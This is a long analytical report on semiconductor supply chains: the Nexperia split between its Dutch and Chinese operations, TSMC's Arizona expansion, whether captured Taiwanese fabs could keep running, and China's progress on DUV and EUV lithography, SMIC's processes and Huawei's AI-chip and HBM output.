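Nexperia, a former part of Philips based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips that go into almost every car and electrical device. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion.

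On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The aim was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). In a letter to parliament, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), the minister accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own.

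Wingtech still owned Nexperia, but the state's order required Nexperia to get approval for strategic decisions, such as moving parts of the company or dismissing executives, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, so on paper Wingtech had lost control of the whole group.

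But much of the group was in China. Nexperia made most of its chips in Europe, at fabs in Hamburg and Manchester, and packaged about 70% of those in China, according to Evertiq (2025). Its largest packaging plant was in Dongguan. S&P Global cites a Wingtech estimate that mainland China had about 80% of Nexperia's capacity for finished products. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that Beijing responded to the Dutch order by banning exports from the Chinese plants, and that some European carmakers soon had only a few days' supply left.

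The managers in China then stopped obeying head office. Nexperia says they took the official seals that make the Chinese companies' documents binding, opened new bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. In late October, Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had refused to pay for them. This left wafers in Europe that could not be packaged there, and the Dongguan packaging plant would run short of wafers.

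Existing stocks reduced the disruption. In a second *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia estimated that the Chinese plant should have enough wafers and finished products for several months. Beijing began granting exemptions from its export ban in November, and the Government of the Netherlands (2025) suspended its order on 19 November as a "constructive step". The court's measures remained in force, and the company remained split. According to Just Auto, the court found in February 2026 that the split had severely disrupted production.

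Nexperia's Chinese half found other wafers, and in December 2025 it told customers that it had secured enough from Chinese suppliers for all of 2026. By August 2026 it was claiming complete Chinese supply chains for two of its main product groups, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). It had also switched from older, smaller wafers to 12-inch ones. The company claims to have shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months, according to a Chinese state outlet's report, *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026).

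Forty billion chips in eleven months is apparently far fewer than the plant shipped before. The whole group used to ship more than 110 billion products a year, about 70% of them from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). At that rate the plant would have shipped about 71 billion in eleven months (110 × 0.7 × 11/12), so forty billion is about 57% of the earlier level. The comparison is rough, and lost foreign customers may explain part of the drop. The recovery was also less smooth than the company's announcements suggest. In March 2026, the Chinese managers said they could not resume production because head office had cut their computer access. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the managers had separated the networks themselves.

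The Dutch side still runs the European fabs and, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026), holds the patents and trademarks used across the group. To replace Dongguan, it is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its 2025 revenue held steady at $2.04 billion, though the split affected only the last quarter, and it booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

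Further court orders have not reunited the company. On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech argues the ruling has no legal effect in China. A court in Dongguan has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets and its stakes in the five subsidiaries. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, which Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) attributes to the dispute.

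Legal control therefore gave the Dutch authorities control of the board, the patents and the plants their own police could enter, but not a factory whose managers and host government refused to cooperate. The same would probably apply if Beijing forced through a purchase of TSMC. The new owner might get the fabs in Taiwan, but the governments hosting TSMC's plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany could do to those plants roughly what the Netherlands did to Nexperia.

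Nexperia is a poor guide to how fast TSMC's output would recover, because many companies can make wafers for simple chips and China already had several of them. Even so, the Chinese plant needed most of a year to build its new supply chain.

### What the cases jointly support

The table compares the four cases with a TSMC fab under a complete allied embargo.

| Case | Experienced staff | Help from machine makers | Other supplies | Output |
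|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Few with large-scale experience | Little or none for smuggled machines | Often of poor quality | Low, and years behind |
| Jinhua | Most of UMC's engineers left | American firms and ASML left | Imports ran out | Stopped in about five months, restarted later |
| SMIC and YMTC | Stayed | American firms left, Dutch and Japanese firms largely stayed | Mostly continued | Continued and improved |
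| Nexperia's Chinese plant | Mostly stayed | No known withdrawal | European wafers stopped | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Captured TSMC | Most might stay | None | Only from China and countries outside the embargo | Untested |

Jinhua and SMIC faced similar American bans with very different results. The contrast suggests that an embargo works fastest when a plant's engineers are still learning its process and all the important suppliers leave together. TSMC's engineers would have experience, but they would lose all those suppliers at once. None of the four cases combines an experienced plant with such a wide withdrawal, so they can't show which would matter more.

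The cases make it harder to believe that a captured fab would be worthless. The Soviet Union narrowed its gap by using machines whose makers had never agreed to supply them, and SMIC and YMTC improved their products after American engineers had left. TSMC's DUV lines could plausibly run for years under Chinese control, and Chinese engineers might improve them.

These cases provide no evidence about EUV, because none of these chipmakers had an EUV machine. The argument that EUV output would collapse without ASML is still good, but SMIC's survival is a reason not to put a precise date on the collapse.

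Preparation may matter as much as the machines. SMIC had almost two years' warning, and a government planning an invasion would choose its own date. China could stockpile photoresist, chemicals and DUV parts on the mainland beforehand, so an analyst who counts only the stocks in Taiwan would underestimate how long the captured fabs could run. EUV parts would be much harder to stockpile, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the machines that use them.

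## Moving a fab's know-how with its owner's help: TSMC in Arizona

At Jinhua and Nexperia, people a plant depended on left or stopped cooperating. In Phoenix, Arizona, TSMC is copying its own processes with help from its machine makers, its largest customers and the American government. It still took about four and a half years from announcing the first plant to making chips there in volume, even though its Taiwanese fabs had already mastered the process.

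### From the announcement to the first chips

In May 2020, TSMC announced a $12 billion fab that would start production in 2024 and process 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm. Construction began in 2021, and the first machines arrived in December 2022. By then TSMC had switched the first fab's plan to 4 nm and started building a second fab, which it scheduled to begin making 3 nm chips in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). More than 10,000 construction workers had helped on the site, according to the company (TSMC, 2022).

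Both dates slipped. In July 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. TSMC wanted to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions replied that the state had enough skilled workers and that TSMC wanted cheaper foreign ones. The two sides reached an agreement that December. C.C. Wei, who succeeded Liu, later blamed regulation as well. He said every step needed a permit, building took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and TSMC had spent $35 million drawing up 18,000 rules for the project.

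The first fab began volume production in late 2024, ahead of its revised date. In January 2024, TSMC delayed the second fab to 2027 or 2028. Liu said then that plans for the fab depended partly on customers and American subsidies, so the delay was partly a business decision. TSMC now expects the fab to start production in the second half of 2027, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026).

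TSMC has built fabs faster elsewhere. Its Nanjing fab began production less than two years after groundbreaking in July 2016. Its Kumamoto fab took 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to mass production in December 2024, compared with about three and a half years for the first Arizona fab. The Nanjing and Kumamoto fabs make older chips, which are easier to produce, but the difference suggests that construction and permits took up much of the time in Arizona. The know-how itself therefore took less than the four and a half years to move.

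### Teaching a new workforce

TSMC began hiring American engineers long before its Arizona fab was ready. It sent about 600 of them to Tainan, Taiwan, for 12 to 18 months to work alongside the people running its 5 nm lines. Some later told reporters that the hours were very long and that many of the documents and meetings were in Chinese. TSMC offers free training programmes for technicians, who don't need a degree.

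Experienced staff also moved from Taiwan to Arizona. According to press accounts from mid-2024, about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

These figures suggest that the transfer required roughly 3,000 person-years of working together, far more than sending a few experts and a set of files would have. The American trainees spent between 600 and 900 person-years in Taiwan, and 1,100 Taiwanese employees would add 2,200 if each spent two years in Phoenix. The estimate is rough because the two years are an assumption and many of the Taiwanese were there to run the plant as well as to teach.

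AiSeek's *TSMC adds $100 billion to Arizona plans* (2026) puts the current workforce in Arizona at 3,500. TSMC expects to need 6,000 people for the first three fabs, so it will have to train many more even if nobody leaves.

Suppliers had to move too, which also took time. The gas company Linde built a plant next to the site, and Taiwanese chemical makers such as Chang Chun and LCY invested in Arizona. Wei said in early 2025 that chemicals cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and that TSMC had found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix.

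### Yields and costs

TSMC says the transfer worked. In October 2024, the head of its American business said the share of working dies in trial production was about four percentage points higher in Phoenix than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Wei has since said that yields in Phoenix and Taiwan are equal, according to t.media.

Neither man gave the yield or the die size, and both matter for AI chips. Suppose 90% of one-square-centimetre phone chips work in Taiwan and 89% in Phoenix, which most people would call equal. By the simple yield formula, about 42% of dies the size of Nvidia's H100 would then work in Taiwan and about 39% in Phoenix.

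Sales are better evidence than these statements. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple expects Phoenix to have made more than 100 million of its chips by the end of 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of processors made there. Customers would be unlikely to buy so many if yields or reliability were poor. But Apple's and AMD's dies are small. Nvidia's large Blackwell dies, which Phoenix has made since 2025, are a harder test, and neither TSMC nor Nvidia has published yields for them.

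Estimates of the extra cost differ partly because they measure different things:

- Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan.
- An analyst at TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more. Machines account for most of the cost, and they cost about the same everywhere.
- AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the same year that her company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona.

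Su's figure is the most useful for judging whether customers will accept American production, because it is what one of them paid. TSMC expects foreign production to reduce its gross margin by 3% to 4% in the next few years, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). If this means percentage points, it would have cost TSMC between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Arizona subsidiary lost NT$14.3 billion (about $440 million) in 2024, TrendForce reports, but it made a profit in the first half of 2025. TSMC can afford the difference, but a company with Samsung's or Intel's foundry results would find it much harder.

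### What TSMC has promised

TSMC has increased its plans four times:

| Announced | Total investment | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more plants, for a total of 12 and the research centre |

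On 4 December 2026, Wei and President Trump broke ground on the fifth fab. Wei announced another $100 billion, and Trump told the crowd that this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the total was still $265 billion. The White House stood by the higher figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). TSMC's figure is the better one to use because TSMC would have to spend the money.

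The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs and two packaging plants, though news reports often mention 12 fabs. Only one fab is producing chips. The second is due in 2027, the third has been under construction since April 2025, and TSMC gave no production date for the fifth. TSMC expects the finished campus to employ more than 18,000 people, about five times as many as now.

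TSMC hasn't published a schedule for spending the $265 billion either. It plans to invest between $60 billion and $64 billion worldwide in 2026, so the Arizona total equals more than four years of investment at that rate. The $265 billion is a plan that TSMC can speed up, slow down or change, as it did with the second fab.

### What Taiwan keeps at home

TSMC says its Phoenix site will make chips at 4, 3 and 2 nm and eventually at A14, the node after 2 nm. Taiwan's government wants new processes to start in Taiwan and stay there for some time. Its officials used to call this rule "N-1", which meant that fabs abroad had to be at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. In late 2025, they said the gap should be two generations, or "N-2".

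The government can enforce this because TSMC needs its permission for large foreign investments. A 2025 change in the law lets the government refuse permission on grounds such as national security. In July 2026, the economics ministry approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the promised total, so the government will have more chances to set conditions.

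Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that, on the day TSMC raised its pledge to $265 billion, Taiwan's cabinet promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island. This is compatible with the plan for A14 in Phoenix, because A14 will not always be the newest node. TSMC expects to start mass production of A14 in 2028 and has recently introduced a new node every two to three years. Under a strict two-generation rule, Phoenix would have to wait until about 2032 to 2034 to make A14.

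It is uncertain whether the government will be that strict. Taiwan now makes 2 nm chips and Phoenix makes 4 nm chips, which belong to the 5 nm generation, so Phoenix is two generations behind. The gap will shrink to one when the second Phoenix fab starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, unless officials count A16, an improved version of 2 nm, as a separate generation. The start of 3 nm production will show how much flexibility Taipei allows.

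### Leverage and resilience

Some Taiwanese fear that the island is giving away the best reason other countries have to protect it. In March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Later that year, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and get the rest from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her government would not agree to that split.

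President Lai Ching-te views the Arizona investment more favourably. He called it the "best model" for building chip supply lines that don't depend on Chinese producers, according to Fortune (2025). Lai and TSMC attributed the March 2025 pledge to customer demand, not American pressure. But NIST, the American standards agency that administers chip subsidies, attributes the next pledge, made in July 2026, to a trade deal from that January in which Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States. These explanations are compatible, since American customers want more chips and their government has offered lower tariffs to companies that build in the United States.

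The American argument is that the United States shouldn't depend on Taiwan, which China might blockade, for chips its whole economy needs. Trump called the March 2025 investment "a matter of economic security" (Fortune, 2025). Even a modest domestic supply would help in a crisis, because the government could reserve it for the armed forces and other urgent uses.

Both sides tend to exaggerate how much Arizona changes. Wei said in 2025 that the six fabs then planned there would eventually provide about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below. North American companies account for about 75% of TSMC's revenue. If those companies need the same share of its most advanced chips, the six fabs could meet at most 40% of that demand (30 ÷ 75), even with no other customers. The four extra plants would raise this figure, but TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The United States would therefore still have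 a strong interest in Taiwan's fabs well into the 2030s. Ma's worry is more reasonable for the period after that, especially if Taipei relaxes its two-generation rule.

### If Taiwan were cut off

If a blockade cut all contact between Phoenix and Taiwan tomorrow, the first fab would be in a much better position than a captured fab in Taiwan, because its machine makers would have every reason to help. At the December ceremony, ASML's chief executive promised to support TSMC in Arizona with machines and specialists, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Some chemicals would need new suppliers, but the companies that serve Intel's large fabs nearby could probably qualify substitutes within months.

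The Phoenix staff would lose access to colleagues in Taiwan who know the process better. Outsiders don't know how often the staff consult them, or how many of the fab's computer systems depend on Taiwan. In the Nexperia dispute, managers said they couldn't resume production without access to head office's systems, which is a reason to worry about that dependence. Still, the Phoenix staff have run the process for two years, and many learned it in Taiwan. Production of existing 4 nm chips would probably dip and then continue, perhaps for years.

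AI companies would get little from it at first, because Phoenix can't turn its wafers into finished accelerators. TSMC sends the Blackwell wafers it makes there to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Its own packaging plants in Arizona aren't open yet, and Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production in nearby Peoria only in early 2028. If the first fab made only H100-sized dies on its originally planned 20,000 wafers a month, it would produce around 580,000 working dies a month at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and most would sit in storage. Amkor's plants in South Korea and Intel's in New Mexico do similar packaging, but they would need time to qualify Nvidia's products and probably couldn't handle nearly that many.

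The Phoenix fabs would also be hard to improve, because TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and makes most of its masks there. Its Arizona research centre is still only planned. The 3 nm fab would be particularly vulnerable before its process is running well, since the people who could fix its problems are mostly in Taiwan. By about 2030, with several fabs and local packaging running, Phoenix could plausibly supply finished AI chips on its own, but it would still be using processes developed elsewhere unless much of TSMC's research staff had moved too.

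### What this implies for an unwilling transfer

TSMC's experience in Arizona is more informative about a captor moving TSMC's processes to plants in mainland China than about one restarting a fab in Taiwan. It is a poor guide to how long a restart would take, because the fab would already have its machines, its process and a trained team.

The most relevant figure is the two years TSMC took to go from the arrival of the first machines to volume production, with hundreds of trainees, about a thousand willing experts from Taiwan and the full support of its suppliers. TSMC's experience in Nanjing suggests that China might construct the plant faster than TSMC did in Arizona. SMIC's engineers also know much more about chipmaking than most new American recruits did, so they would need less teaching.

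Two of Arizona's advantages would be hard to reproduce for anyone who captured TSMC's fabs. The American trainees learned on lines that were running well, whereas captured fabs would probably be idle for weeks or months and could then run short of supplies. The Taiwanese experts also had good reason to explain problems that no document mentioned. Under coercion, they could hand over every file a manager requested and still withhold details the manager didn't know about.

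For processes that use only DUV machines, China might therefore need two to four years to turn captured know-how into better yields at its own plants, and doing it in two would require a lot of cooperation. This range is a guess based largely on one company's experience. For 5 nm and below, the same engineers could teach SMIC very little of practical use until China had EUV machines.

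## Estimating how fast China can rebuild the chain

At 5 nm and below, the value of anything China learned from TSMC depends on when China has its own EUV machines. That date matters even without a war, because it affects how long foreign governments can hold back China's AI chips by refusing to sell it equipment. Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

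### A ladder from demonstration to volume

An analyst should start by fixing the goal. Making 7 nm chips with Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist is much easier than making 3 nm chips with no foreign supplies at all. The analyst then lists the steps that China can't yet do for itself and places each on a ladder:

1. Laboratory demonstration: the principle works, perhaps only briefly and with its inventors standing by.
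2. Working prototype: a complete machine or process runs.
3. First good wafer: someone uses it to make chips that work.
4. Acceptable yield: enough of the chips work to justify their cost.
5. Volume production: fabs run it day and night on thousands of wafers a month.

The whole chain is rebuilt only when its last step reaches the state of the art. Different teams can work on different steps at once, so the total time isn't the sum of the times for each step.

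Taking the latest best-guess date among the parts of the chain gives too early a date for the whole chain. If a light source, a set of mirrors and a photoresist each have an even chance of being ready by 2035, and their progress is independent, the chance that all three will be ready by then is one in eight. China's government is paying for all three, so they may well succeed or fail together, and the chance is probably between one in eight and one in two.

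A government can also pay for volume production before the yield is acceptable. China makes several of its most important chip products this way. It produces them in large numbers, but each one takes far more wafers and machine time than it would at TSMC or SK Hynix.

### How announcements mislead

News reports often make the second rung sound like the fifth. In July 2026, reports that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion DUV machines cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The company planned to make about five of the machines that year.

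There have been several false alarms. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), for years China's main maker of lithography machines, announced a 28 nm machine in 2023, but no fab has put it into use. In March 2025, Chinese media claimed that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) asked Korean experts why China publicises such early work. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that one aim is to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects have to show results. Ahn adds that Esol, a Korean maker of inspection equipment, could truthfully claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean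 very little for commercial chipmaking.

But China may be making progress that hasn't been reported. Its most advanced EUV prototype had been running for most of a year before journalists found out.

### Home-grown DUV machines

Immersion machines, the most advanced DUV equipment, print finer patterns by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The new Chinese producer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and plans to make about 20 machines in 2027.

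ChinaTechNews' *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) reports that ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Twenty machines would be about 12% of ASML's 2027 capacity and fewer than half of the roughly 45 DUV machines a year that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

Aishengna's machines seem to be between the second and third rungs. The first are due to go to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing, and nobody has published results from production wafers. Outsiders don't know how fast the machines run or how precisely they align one layer with the next (overlay). ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), technology policy adviser Paul Triolo doubts that Chinese machines can soon run around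 the clock for a whole year, as a commercial fab needs them to.

Many critical parts for the Chinese-made machines still come from Japan, and delays at suppliers have limited production in 2026. An embargo that included Japan could therefore stop production of these machines too.

The July news doesn't necessarily contradict the forecast that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a month earlier. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* put large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. The group already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and judged the company's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to sell a machine suited to 7 nm, and TSMC took another three to start commercial production at that node with DUV. Adding eight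 or 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

The Swiss bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Both forecasts could be right, because a machine can be good enough for 28 nm chips, or for the coarser layers of a 7 nm chip, years before it can print the finest layers.

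Chinese toolmakers also have a better chance of finding customers than they used to. SMEE developed a 90 nm machine in 2011 but sold almost no units, because fabs could buy better machines from ASML. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. In 2025 they bought over 40% of their etching and deposition equipment from Chinese companies but only 18% of their lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that China has stockpiled enough ASML equipment for several years of expansion, so chipmakers may be able to wait for better Chinese machines.

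### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the most detailed account of China's EUV programme, and it relies on anonymous sources with knowledge of the project. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produces EUV light, but when the report came out in December 2025, the mirrors still needed a lot of work and the machine had made no working chips.

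The government wants working chips from this machine by 2028, and people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even if they are right, the programme would then have reached only the third rung. ASML's history gives some idea of how long the rest might take:

| Year | ASML's progress with EUV |
|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype |
| 2006–2008 | Demonstration machines delivered to research centres |
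| 2008 | AMD and IBM use one to print a layer of a working test chip |
| 2010 | First full prototype for chipmakers |
| 2017 | First machine for volume production |
| 2019 | First commercial chips |

ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and 11 of those years came after the first working test chip. If China makes its first chips with EUV in 2030 and then takes the same 11 years, it will have commercial chips in 2041. If it takes half as long, it will have them in 2035 or 2036.

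The AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen machine with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. At the same pace, China would do so between 2037 and 2039. The comparison is rather generous to China, because ASML's demonstration machines could already print chips. But part of ASML's delay came from choices that China won't have to repeat, such as trying to make plasma from xenon before switching to tin.

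In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao claims to have made 90% of it with Chinese parts and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 600 watts, 40 times as powerful. At 15 watts, a machine that normally prints 200 wafers an hour would print about five.

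EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) adds that Langdao's product page describes a "low-power" source that can run for more than 100 hours, though it is unclear whether Langdao displayed this model. A low-power source may be useful for inspecting masks, which needs much less light than printing wafers.

Other Chinese groups are further ahead on particular measures. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. Another, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, turns 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with about 5.5% for a commercially viable source. No group is known to have combined enough power, efficiency and reliability in one source. Even with a perfect source, China would still need mirrors like Zeiss's and a suitable photoresist. Chinese companies have barely begun work on EUV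 photoresists and supply less than 1% of even the kinds that DUV machines use.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML's DUV machines. To pack lines more closely than one exposure allows, engineers can divide a layer between two masks. They print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. If the second pattern lands a few nanometres off, some wires may touch or end up too thin.

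Another method avoids much of this alignment problem. Engineers print a temporary line, deposit a thin film on its sides, then remove the line, which leaves two narrow walls of film. Repeating the process gives four. They then need further exposures to cut the walls where the circuit requires a break.

Multiple patterning, as engineers call these methods, takes more machine time. If a layer needs four exposures, a machine that prints 330 wafers an hour finishes that layer on about 80 an hour. The extra etching and deposition steps also take up time on other machines.

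The extra passes also lower the yield. In a hypothetical chip with ten very fine layers that each need three extra passes, losing 0.5% of the dies in each pass would mean losing 14% over the 30 extra passes. TrendForce (2025) considers DUV workable at 7 nm but considers its costs and yields increasingly hard to sustain below that.

SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3, which some analysts describe as 5 nm-class and others as 7 nm. The research group Epoch AI gives its density as 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is roughly halfway between TSMC's original 7 nm process, at about 91 million, and its 5 nm process, at about 138 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise the density by about 20% and will probably appear in a Huawei chip in late 2028. It would then roughly match the 5 nm process TSMC was selling in 2020.

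SMIC does not publish its yields. American Affairs describes them as low and inconsistent for Huawei's most advanced designs, and Tom's Hardware reports substantially fewer good dies per wafer than on TSMC's equivalent nodes. Huawei's designs also suggest low yields, because it gave up a lot of computing power per chip to get more chips that work. Its main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a simple yield formula predicts that 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. With 0.5, the figures are 4% and 14%.

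JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months at TSMC on similar nodes. The longer cycle delays deliveries and slows learning, because SMIC's engineers get fewer chances each year to test a change and improve the yield.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs most of China's home-grown AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 total of 800,000. The estimate depends mainly on where Huawei can get memory:

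| Processor | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Unit counts overstate Huawei's output because its processors are weaker than Nvidia's. The 1.5 million Ascends have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

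Other figures count dies instead of processors. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including existing stock. The 910C and the 950 both use two dies, so this would be enough for about 800,000 processors. Epoch AI's estimate is higher but agrees with a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

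Huawei can't keep relying on foreign HBM as much as it has. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. The main domestic source is CXMT. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for a total yield of about 25%.

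Taller stacks will be harder to make. If 70% of stacks with eight memory dies survive and each die adds the same risk, only about 59% of stacks with 12 dies would survive. CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit HBM production, since ordinary memory currently earns it more and yields over three times as much storage per wafer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to help raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

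Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though the memory shortage would ease considerably. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these gives a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving a gap of about 100 times.

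HBM is therefore the slowest step today, but by the end of the decade, having to make processors without EUV will probably limit Huawei more than HBM does. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Wang and colleagues' analysis, so the two sources would share any error in those figures. The comparison also covers only Huawei. Cambricon and other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory, so adding them would not close most of the gap.

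### Hiring people who already know how

China has tried to save time by hiring engineers who gained their experience elsewhere. According to Brazil and Brazil, SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, left TSMC for the mainland in 2000, and TSMC later successfully sued SMIC for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets.

The most important recruit was Liang Mong Song, who had worked for TSMC and Samsung. When he joined SMIC in 2017, the company was still having trouble with its 28 nm process. It began selling 14 nm chips in late 2019 and had made some chips at 7 nm by 2022. The AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers he brought with him for making SMIC a global player.

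In a 2020 letter to SMIC's board, Liang credited the work from 28 nm to 7 nm to a team of more than 2,000 engineers under his leadership. For most of that time, SMIC could also buy nearly any machine except EUV. His success is good evidence that an experienced leader can speed up a company that already has equipment and a large staff. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly China can learn to build the equipment.

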